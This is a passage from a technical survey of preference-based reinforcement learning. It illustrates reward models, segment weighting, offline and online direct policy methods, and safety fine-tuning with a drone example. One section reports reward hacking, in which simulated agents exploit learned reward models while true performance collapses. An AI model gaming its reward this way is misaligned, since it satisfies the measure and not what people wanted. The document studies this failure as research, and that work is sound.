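where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. Every action in a segment has the same weight. If the clean flight has a total advantage of 3 and the scraping flight 1, the clean one counts 7.4 times as much when $\lambda = 1$ and only 1.6 times as much when $\lambda = 4$.

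A small $\lambda$ makes the policy copy a handful of the best segments, while a large one makes it copy all of them, including the badly flown ones. Taranovic and colleagues set $\lambda$ using the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of segments that contribute to the update. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the two flights it is 1.3 when $\lambda = 1$ and 1.9 when $\lambda = 4$. On the robot-arm tasks they chose $\lambda$ so that the effective sample size was 10% of the data.

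The cleanest test keeps the same advantage network and changes only whether the policy update uses segments or single steps. The table shows average success rates for two network designs on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted answers.

| Comparisons | Segments, simple network | Single steps, simple network | Segments, transformer | Single steps, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
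| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

Taranovic and colleagues also trained one advantage network on 64-step segments and then shortened the segments used in the policy update. The success rate fell from 78% with 64-step segments to 70% with 16 steps and 64% with 8 steps. This drop supports their explanation, because the advantage network was the same each time.

The gains over other methods are smaller. With 500 comparisons, the best competing method reached 73.5%, and imitating all the data reached 57%. With 50 comparisons, the best competing method was less than two points behind.

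The set-up also favours weighting whole segments. The data came from four policies ranging from poor to expert, so good actions tended to occur together in the same segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions are mixed at random. A flight in which a drone approaches a gap perfectly but clips the frame on the way out would be difficult for PAWS, which gives the approach and the mistake equal weight. The scripted annotator also judged segments by summing the expert policy's log-probabilities for the actions. These correspond to advantages, so its answers fitted the assumed preference model unusually well.

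A small test with people suggests the same. Ten people who were not involved in the research each made 50 comparisons on two tasks. On the door-opening task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, against 77% for the best competitor. On the button-pressing task, the figures were 57% and 55%, a difference too small to show which method is better.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps step rewards but replaces the sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. Steps that resemble expert behaviour get more weight, so the moment in the gap could count for more than the long approach. However, the method requires examples of expert behaviour, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

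### Exploiting the reward model's mistakes

Policy training finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and mostly scripted comparisons. They then froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

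New agents trained on the finished reward model never did significantly better than the originals, even though a finished model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found ways to earn predicted reward without playing well.

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it was not trained on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how little this accuracy can guarantee. They fitted reward models to 52,326 scripted comparisons on each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, then trained policies on the models.

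| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor policy training cannot explain these failures. On the reaching task, the reward model gave the bad policy an average return of 45 and the good one 3.4, so training had succeeded in optimizing the learned reward.

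The arm in the reaching task folded up and spun very fast. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the original data, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed, and the policy collected far more of that bonus than any recorded trajectory had. In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward progress in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A drone could fail in the same way if every recorded flight approached the gap from one side and the model rewarded distance travelled towards the far side.

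Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the model fits the comparisons but has learned the wrong reason for them. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a lot on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs.

Planning against a reward model causes similar trouble, even without training a policy on it. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used a planner that simulates 256 variations of a short action sequence, scores them with the reward model and carries out the first action of their weighted average. A temperature parameter controls how strongly the highest-scoring sequences dominate it.

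In one experiment, a reward model was fitted to one researcher's 300 comparisons of a robot arm opening a drawer, and it was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with a gentle search but never with a hard search, when it usually pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. With a hard search using the true reward, the arm opened the drawer every time.

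The problem seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner mostly chooses between very similar plans, so it depends on the distinctions that people find hardest, while the accuracy figure came mostly from easier ones.

### Whether fresh comparisons correct the errors

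The standard reply is that this exploitation happens because the reward model has stopped learning. If the drone starts circling, the annotator rejects those clips, and the next reward model scores circling lower. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, the agents' scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but they recovered. The Pong rallies support the same conclusion.

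Bakshi and Bose got a similar benefit with a fixed total of 500 scripted comparisons. They used half of them on trajectories from the planner, and the average return under a hard search rose from 504 to 834. This was the most effective remedy they tried, although the arm still failed to open the drawer in 2 of 10 runs.

Tien and colleagues had less success in what they describe as a preliminary test. They repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons involving them to the data, and continued training the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model was still very accurate on test comparisons, but the policy was still poor. This may be because the older comparisons outweighed the new ones, though Tien and colleagues did not investigate this. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by keeping only the latest 3,000 comparisons.

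Some errors in a reward model remain however many comparisons it is trained on. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. Annotators can reject every clip of spilled food, but the model has no input from which it could learn why. The same would happen if people watching a drone objected to it flying close to bystanders and the reward model received only the drone's position and speed.

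People can also introduce new errors while correcting old ones. In part of the experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, contractors tried to encourage the agent by tending to prefer clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Human answers led to clearly worse results than scripted ones on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

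So there is good reason to keep collecting preferences during training, but most of the evidence that this prevents the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model comes from scripted annotators, which detect every drop in the true reward. A person has to recognise the problem in a clip lasting a second or two. The policy also has to exploit an error before anyone can reject the resulting behaviour, which is harmless in a simulator but could break a real drone's propellers.

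## Learning a policy directly from a fixed set of comparisons

Sometimes a team cannot collect new comparisons. It may have recorded flights, a few hundred judgements about them and no permission to fly an untested policy. Errors in a reward model then go uncorrected, because no annotator sees the behaviour they cause, such as a drone flying in circles. Since 2023, several groups have proposed methods for this offline setting that skip the reward model and train the policy directly to agree with the judgements.

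### Replacing the advantage with the policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model, in which people favour the clip whose actions have the higher total advantage under the best policy. With $\sigma^+$ for the preferred clip, $\sigma^-$ for the rejected one and a discount factor of 1, it gives

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+} A^*(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

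Fitting a network to $A^*$ and then extracting a policy from it is difficult because most functions that a network can represent are not the optimal advantage of any reward. Enforcing the condition that an optimal advantage must satisfy is impractical when actions are continuous.

The way around this comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a small bonus for staying unpredictable. The agent maximises the sum of $r_t - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective no longer puts everything on a single action. It spreads its probability according to

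$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \quad\text{so}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an action that the best policy takes half the time has an advantage of −0.69, and one that it takes 5% of the time has −3.0. The policy and the advantage function therefore contain the same information. Substituting one for the other in the regret model gives a loss that involves only the policy being trained:

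$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma^-} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Training now resembles fitting a classifier. It needs no reward model, no value estimates and no new flights.

### One pair with numbers

This example compares the clean flight through the gap with the one that scrapes the frame, each cut to three steps, with $\alpha = 1$. The table shows the probability the policy gives to each recorded action before and after some training.

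| Flight | Before | Product | After | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (preferred) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Scrapes the frame | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.06 |

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the clean flight starts at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.33, with a loss of 1.10. After training it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75, with a loss of 0.29. With a smaller $\alpha$, the policy must favour the clean flight more strongly to reach the same prediction. At $\alpha = 0.1$, reaching 0.75 requires the clean flight's product to be about 59,000 times the other flight's.

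Learning the policy directly removes the undetermined constant found in reward models, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1 and so cannot all increase together. Hejna and colleagues also prove that with unlimited comparisons from an annotator who follows the regret model, the method recovers the best policy. A second guarantee, that the learned policy is always optimal for some reward function, is weak because every policy is optimal for the reward $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which need not match what the annotator wants.

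Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models, is the special case in which both clips last one step and start in the same state. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action.

### Probability that escapes to unrecorded actions

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two products. If the policy gave the clean flight 0.018 and the scraping flight 0.006, the prediction would still be 0.75. The missing probability would have gone to actions that appear in neither clip, such as a hard dive that nobody has recorded. With a few hundred comparisons and a huge number of possible situations, many policies fit the answers equally well, and some are dangerous.

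Hejna and colleagues break the tie by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy with products of 0.18 and 0.06 has a loss of 0.86, while the one with 0.018 and 0.006 has a loss of 1.67. Training then favours policies that stay close to the recordings. In most of their experiments, they first trained the policy to imitate the recordings, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

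Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a script compared 64-step segments by regret, using an expert policy's value estimates. With 10,000 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks than fitting a reward model and running offline reinforcement learning on it. When the policy's inputs were camera images instead of positions, the two approaches performed about equally on most tasks, but contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to train and the other approach took 16.5.

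The method's lead grew when the scripted annotator compared every pair among 2,500 segments. That is about 3.1 million comparisons, which a person could supply only by ranking all 2,500. The annotator's answers also followed exactly the preference model that the method assumes. The competing method may have benefited from these answers too, because the optimal advantage is an unusually easy reward to learn from.

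### If the annotator judges by return

The derivation holds only if people judge by regret. In the earlier distance example, an annotator who judges by return prefers the drone hovering 2 metres from its goal to the one flying in from 5 metres away. A reward model fitted to many such answers can learn that being close is good, and a drone trained on it will fly to the goal. Contrastive preference learning treats the same answer as evidence that hovering was the better decision, so it makes hovering more probable.

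Knox and colleagues found this mismatch harmful in simulation. The method also has to assume how heavily the annotator discounts later steps, and Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that this discounting would be difficult to communicate to a person.

### Keeping the reward inside a value function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the ordinary assumption that people judge by return and remove only the separate reward network. Offline reinforcement learning already trains a function $Q(s,a)$, the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. That return is the immediate reward plus the discounted value $V$ of the next state, so rearranging gives the reward:

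$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If tilting left is worth 10, the next state is worth 8 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the implied reward is $10 - 0.9 \times 8 = 2.8$. The algorithm puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts $Q$ to fit the comparisons. It then updates $V$ to reflect a better policy and repeats both steps. Finally, it extracts a policy that favours recorded actions with a high $Q$.

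The constant is undetermined in this method too, and here it causes harm because raising it also raises $Q$, which can then grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise large implied rewards. When they removed the penalty, the score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 74 to 10.

With scripted answers on five robot-arm tasks, inverse preference learning and a conventional reward model mostly performed similarly. On a button-pressing task, the reward model did better with 500 comparisons (66% against 53%) but worse with 4,000 (78% against 90%). Inverse preference learning needs no separate reward model, but it still learns a reward implicitly. Both that reward and the policy keep changing during training, which sometimes made learning unstable, and performance often peaked before training ended.

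### Staying close to the preferred actions

The method of An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, assumes neither return nor regret. It assumes only that a good policy acts more like the preferred clip than the rejected one. For each recorded step, it measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded action, and it averages these distances over the clip to get $d(\pi,\sigma)$. Training maximises

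$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is again below 1, so that the policy cannot drift away from both clips for free. The measure is crude for a drone. A small error in thrust counts the same in open air as it does a few centimetres from the frame.

People had labelled only 100 to 500 pairs for each task, so An and colleagues first trained a preference model to predict which of two clips the annotator would choose. The preference model then labelled pairs from a much larger collection of recordings, and the policy learned from those labels. Because the preference model could give very different answers for two almost identical clips, they added a penalty for such differences.

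Hejna and colleagues used a similar predictor in their tests with human answers. So when labels are scarce, both methods still train a model of the annotator. This model gives the policy no step-by-step reward to exploit, but the policy learns from the model's wrong labels. An and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model noise in the human answers or use the predictor's confidence.

The method's most striking result is on a simulated hand that turns a pen, where it scored 76 on average, compared with 48 for the best reward-model competitor and 53 for reinforcement learning with the true reward. The preferences may have contributed little to this score, since an audit covered later found that most of these human labels contradict the true reward. Staying close to the recorded pen movements could explain much of it.

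### The same human answers, different methods

All three groups also tested their methods on a public set of human comparisons for two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each robot has "expert" recordings, which mix mediocre and expert runs, and "replay" recordings, which come from a policy that was still learning. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. All three groups compared their methods with Preference Transformer, which fits a large reward model, so the table gives the range of scores they reported for it.

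| Recordings | Preference Transformer | Carefully tuned reward model | Inverse preference learning | Contrastive preference learning | Direct preference-based policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 68–87 | 103 | 75 | 109 | 107 |
| Hopper, replay | 60–85 | 70 | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Walker, expert | 110 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Walker, replay | 43–77 | 69 | 60 | 48 | 51 |

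No method is clearly best. On the hopper's replay data, Preference Transformer's score varies by 25 points between reports, while the other methods score within 4 points of each other. Hejna and Sadigh produced the tuned reward model, raising its score on that dataset from a previously published 12 to 70 with better tuning and data augmentation. Some of the apparent advantage of direct methods in this literature probably comes from comparing them with weak baselines.

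On the walker's replay data, all three newer methods did worse than the tuned reward model. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the annotator, a single person following rules planned in advance, did not judge by regret. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the three methods don't assume regret.

### Learning the environment before the preferences

A few hundred comparisons say little about how a robot moves, but unlabelled recordings say a lot. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, use this in a method called FB-PbRL. Before anyone expresses a preference, it learns to predict which states the agent will visit later if it takes a given action now. It splits this prediction into two networks, a "forward" one, $F$, and a "backward" one, $B$:

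$$\text{future visits to } s' \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s').$$

The vector $z$, typically a few hundred numbers, represents a task. For any $z$, the matching policy picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. Pre-training thus produces a family of policies, and the comparisons are needed only to select one.

To do so, the method averages $B$ over each clip to get a vector $b(\sigma)$ and looks for the $z$ that points more towards preferred clips than rejected ones:

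$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(z^\top b(\sigma^+) - z^\top b(\sigma^-)\big).$$

If the networks stay fixed, every local optimum of this search is also a global optimum. The derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the outputs of $B$, with weights $z$. Yang and colleagues say that the search removes the need for a reward model, but it would be more accurate to say that it reduces the reward model to a few hundred numbers. The full method then adjusts $F$, $B$ and $z$ together, because the general-purpose networks may represent the chosen task poorly.

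They tested it on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 scripted comparisons each. Each row of the table gives the average score over four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. The last column gives results for a variant that keeps the pre-training but learns an ordinary reward model from the comparisons.

| Tasks | Best earlier preference method | Search for $z$ only | Full FB-PbRL | Pre-training plus reward model |
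|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 313 | 424 | 622 | 537 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 601 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 | 714 |
| Point moving through a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 | – |

The margins over earlier methods are large, but the last column shows that much of the gain comes from pre-training. On the cheetah and the walker, pre-training with a reward model accounts for over two thirds of the improvement. Dropping the reward model makes more of a difference on the four-legged robot.

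Cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the scores on the four-legged robot by only about 10%. But the method still relied on a large set of recordings, with 5 million steps of exploratory movement for each robot. A real drone making ten decisions a second would have to fly for about 139 hours, much of it erratically, to record that many steps.

The results with human answers are less clear. On 200 comparisons of a robot arm pressing a button, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, and the best competitor 70%. On two pen datasets with 100 comparisons each, FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89, while the method of An and colleagues scored 76 and 75. Yang and colleagues had added components to FB-PbRL for the pen task because the basic version failed on it, and these may partly explain the 14-point lead on the second dataset.

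### Making a trained policy safer

A drone team may already have a policy that flies fast enough but want it to stop taking risks. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to this case. It starts with 100 safe trajectories, 20 unsafe ones, and a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that imitates high-reward recordings regardless of danger.

DPO needs two actions for the same state, and recordings almost never contain that. For each state in a safe trajectory, the program therefore draws an alternative from the current policy and treats the recorded action as preferred. In an unsafe trajectory it does the reverse. With $a^+$ for the preferred action and $a^-$ for the other, the loss for each pair is

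$$-\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy responds. A further term rewards imitation of the safe trajectories. Without it, the policy became safer but performed the task much worse.

A program sorts whole trajectories by whether their total cost exceeds a threshold, and the preference within each pair is assumed from that sorting, without anyone comparing the two. This assumption is often wrong. Verma and colleagues found that the share of contradictory pairs fell during training from about 70% to 62% on a running task, and from 54% to 38% on a walking task.

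The adapted policies still met the safety limit on 11 of 12 simulated tasks. The exception was a car driving in circles. Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained, yet across the 12 tasks the average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65. One of the tasks involves a drone, and there the case for PREFINE is weak:

| Policy on the simulated drone task | Reward | Cost (safe below 1) |
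|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 6.77 |
| PREFINE | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Plain imitation of safe trajectories | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Imitation alone gave almost the same reward at a far lower cost. It was less reliable elsewhere and exceeded the limit on half of the 12 tasks.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) let annotators judge separately which of two clips is better and whether each clip is safe. They learn from the comparisons with contrastive preference learning and use the safety labels to constrain the policy. An annotator could then prefer a fast flight that scrapes the frame and still mark it as unsafe, without having to decide how much extra speed would justify a scrape.

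### Behaviour missing from the recordings

These methods can learn only from judgements about recorded behaviour. In the maze experiment of Yang and colleagues, every run starts in the top-left room and the recordings rarely reach the bottom-right one. FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room and 6 when it was in the bottom-right. The best of the other preference methods scored only 78 with the bottom-right goal, so collecting more judgements about the same recordings would probably not have helped much.

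A policy can still do better than any single recording by combining good parts of several recordings. Hejna and colleagues found that contrastive preference learning consistently beat imitation of the best recorded runs. A drone could learn a clean approach from one flight and a clean exit from another. But if every recorded flight passes through the gap slowly, the policy can't learn to pass through fast from comparisons of those flights, and the terms that keep it near the recordings discourage faster flight.

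Small errors also cause problems. If a gust pushes the drone half a metre to the left of every recorded path, no comparison covers its new position, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network happens to generalise. An annotator would spot a bad recovery at once, but only after someone has flown the policy and shown them the clip.

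## Learning a policy directly while comparisons are collected

A team that can keep asking annotators during training can also train a policy without a reward model. It uses each batch of answers to update the policy, flies the updated policy and asks again. If the drone drifts somewhere that no earlier flight covered, the next batch of comparisons includes that behaviour. The difficulty is that this takes many answers.

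### Ranking whole policies

Evolutionary search is the oldest approach of this kind. In each round, it generates, say, seven random variations of a policy's weights, keeps the best three and centres the next round's variations on them. The search uses only the ranking of the seven policies, so comparisons can replace returns, as they did in a version published in 2014.

One policy outranks another if its flights would win more than half of their comparisons against the other's. These rankings can form a cycle. Suppose an annotator orders nine flights from worst (1) to best (9). Policy A flew numbers 2, 4 and 9, policy B flew 1, 6 and 8, and policy C flew 3, 5 and 7. A's flights beat B's in five of the nine possible pairings, B's beat C's in five, and C's beat A's in five. The 2014 method ranks policies by how many others each one outranks, which leaves these three tied but gives a usable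 order in most larger groups.

Chance also affects individual flights, so the method keeps flying both policies until it is confident which one wins more often. If one policy's true win rate is 60%, reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 185 flights from each policy under a standard bound. The method then compares every flight of one policy with every flight of the other, so ranking two policies takes about 34,000 comparisons. A human annotator could not make that many, but the original experiments needed no annotator because a program compared simulated cancer treatments by a fixed rule that put survival first.

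### A random nudge and a vote

A ranking shows which variation is better but not by how much. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, recover the size of the difference from how strongly annotators agree. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates a gradient from outcomes alone, without differentiating anything. Each update has five steps:

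1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of the policy's $d$ weights, and make a second policy by moving the weights a distance $\mu$ in that direction.
2. Fly both policies $N$ times and pair the flights.
3. Ask $M$ annotators about each pair, and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the altered policy's flight.
4. Convert each share into a difference in return and average the differences.
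5. Move the original weights along $v$ if the average is positive, and the opposite way if it is negative.

The conversion in step 4 runs the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. The inverse of the logistic function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, turns a probability into a difference in return. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)v.$$

Suppose that 73%, 50% and 62% of annotators prefer the altered drone's flight in three pairs. The differences are 0.99, 0 and 0.49, which average 0.49, so the weights move towards the altered policy. The factor $d$ is needed because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the best one. Most of the movement in each step therefore doesn't improve the policy, and only the average over many steps points in the right direction.

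The size of the difference depends entirely on how much the annotators disagree. A 49-to-1 vote gives a difference of 3.9, but a unanimous vote gives an infinite one, so Zhang and Ying keep the vote shares slightly above 0 and below 1. The formula also treats two flights as nearly equal whenever the vote is close to even. If half of the annotators like fast flying and half like cautious flying, the vote may split 50–50 even though each group strongly prefers one of the flights.

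Zhang and Ying's method works even when the same action can have different results. DPO's derivation requires an action to always have the same result, which is true of adding a word to a sentence but not of flying a drone in gusty wind. Zhang and Ying need only the average difference between two policies, and the effect of gusts averages out over enough flights.

They prove that the number of answers needed grows no faster than

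$$\frac{d^8H^3}{\epsilon^5},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, where $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory and $\epsilon$ is the squared size of the remaining gradient. Doubling the number of weights multiplies this bound by about 256, and even a small drone policy has thousands of weights. The bound is a worst case, and practice may be much kinder. The guarantee is also local. It promises a policy that no small change would improve, and a drone that hovers safely in front of the gap might qualify.

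The experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. Each move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way, as if a strong wind were blowing. For every update, 1,000 scripted annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs, giving a million answers. The final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO and −4.13 for DPO. Each figure has a margin of 0.09, so the lead over the reward model is slight. The policy had only 100 adjustable numbers and was trained on a million answers per update, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs when answers are scarce. In a second set of runs with a different preference model, cutting the panel from 1,000 annotators to 100 lowered the final return only from 2.13 to 2.02, although training became less steady.

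The method requires a known formula linking differences in return to votes. A follow-up, *Sign-SZPO* (2025), addresses the case where that formula is unknown. Comparisons also show only how flights differ, so they can't establish whether any one flight is safe enough. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore adds a yes-or-no question about whether a single trajectory is harmless.

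### Using the gradient of the policy itself

Random nudges ignore something the algorithm already knows, which is how each weight affects the probability of each recorded action. Ordinary policy gradients use this knowledge, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, adapted them to pairs. Their method, P3O, was designed for language models and treats a whole answer as one action. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, drawn from the current policy, the gradient is the average of

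$$\tfrac12\,(r_1-r_2)\,\nabla\big[\log\pi(y_1)-\log\pi(y_2)\big].$$

The update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Adding the same constant to both rewards therefore doesn't change the update. But PPO has to learn the average reward for each prompt, so this constant, which comparisons don't determine, can affect its training.

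The original P3O took the difference $r_1-r_2$ from a trained reward model. Inferring this difference from votes, as Zhang and Ying do, removes the need for a reward model. But P3O still requires both items in a pair to start from the same state and run to the end. Annotators would therefore have to watch complete drone flights, and a long flight can contain both excellent and terrible flying.

SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, removes both restrictions. In each round, the current policy becomes a fixed reference policy and flies several trajectories. The program cuts these into segments of $L$ steps and draws random pairs of segments, which may come from different flights and moments. Several annotators vote on each pair, and the inverse logistic function turns their votes into a difference $D$. As in the return-plus-future account of preferences, $D$ includes what the annotators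 expect to happen after each segment.

The program then adjusts the policy several times before flying again. After the first adjustment, the recorded segments come from a slightly outdated policy, so SP3O reweights them by importance sampling. The weight of a segment is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The wind and the physics affect both probabilities equally and cancel, so the weight is the product of the ratios of the action probabilities. The clean flight in the previous section's example had action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which training raised to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The ratios are 1.2, 1.25 and 1.2, so this flight has a weight of 1.8.

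Let $\rho_k$ be these ratios for the first segment under the policy in training, and $\rho'_k$ the ratios for the second segment under the policy from one adjustment earlier. The average of $D\prod_k\rho_k\rho'_k$ over all pairs estimates how much better the newer policy is than the older one. SP3O maximises a cautious version of it by minimising

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\min\Big(D\prod_k\rho_k\rho'_k,\ \ D\prod_k\mathrm{clip}(\rho_k)\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho'_k)\Big),$$

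where $N_p$ is the number of pairs and, as in PPO, clipping keeps each ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the middle action's ratio of 1.25 becomes 1.2, and the clean flight's weight falls from 1.8 to 1.73. Only the first segment's ratios depend on the policy in training, so the program also enters every pair in reverse order with the sign of $D$ flipped. The preferred segment then becomes more probable and the rejected one less so.

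Clipping controls single actions much better than whole segments. If each of fifty actions has a ratio of 1.2, the product is about 9,100, so a long segment can still dominate an update. Even so, in tests, clipping did better than a penalty on overall policy change on two of three simulated robots, and about equally well on the third.

### Why segments can stand in for whole flights

It isn't obvious that judgements of short segments should lead to the same policy as judgements of whole flights. Assmus and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two gradients point in the same direction:

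$$\nabla J_{\text{segment}}=(1-\gamma^L)\,\nabla J_{\text{full}}.$$

Here $J_{\text{full}}$ is the policy's average discounted return over whole trajectories, and $J_{\text{segment}}$ is its average score on segments. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 20-step segments, the segment gradient is 18% as long as the full gradient, but a larger step size can make up for the difference.

The proof uses two facts. First, a segment's score includes the return expected after it ends, so an action that sets up a success 100 steps later still gets credit. Second, if the program draws early segments more often than late ones, in line with the discount factor, the segments give each state the same weight as the full discounted objective does. In the robot experiments, the researchers drew all segments with equal probability, partly for simplicity and partly because they judged the policies by undiscounted reward.

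The two segments in a pair may start in very different positions. A drone that starts lined up with the gap will probably win, however it flies. This adds noise to each answer but doesn't bias the gradient, because over many random pairs a lucky start benefits good and bad actions alike.

The theorem requires the reference policy and the policy in training to be the same, which is exactly true only for the first update after each batch of flights. It also requires annotators to correctly predict the return after each segment. An annotator who judges only what is on the screen would give no credit for an approach whose benefits come after the segment ends, and the theorem would no longer apply.

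### Segments that are too short or too long

Assmus and colleagues allow for an error of up to $\nu$ in the annotator's prediction of the future. If annotators watch $N$ steps of behaviour in total, the error in the estimated segment score is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,N}}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term is sampling error, which grows with $L$ because annotators can view fewer long segments in the same time. The second term is the annotator's error in judging what happens after the segment ends. It shrinks with $L$ because the annotator sees more of the flight and the rest is discounted more heavily.

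The table shows this calculation for $\gamma=0.99$, 95% confidence and 90,000 steps of viewing, with an annotator who may be wrong by up to 20 on a scale where the maximum return is 100.

| Segment length | Sampling error | Annotator's error | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| 50 steps | 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 200 steps | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 steps | 20.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

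The best of these lengths is 200 steps. Very short segments would compare more favourably if the annotator were never wrong by more than 5. But the bound applies to segments flown by the policy being evaluated, so it leaves out the importance weights, which are another reason to avoid long segments. It also accounts for the number of steps watched but not the number of answers, although choosing between two clips takes effort however short they are.

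Assmus and colleagues checked the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with segments of 5 to 40 steps, six viewing budgets and 4,000 seeds. The best segment length increased with the budget, as the bound predicts, because a larger budget reduces the sampling error and so allows longer segments.

### Results on three simulated robots

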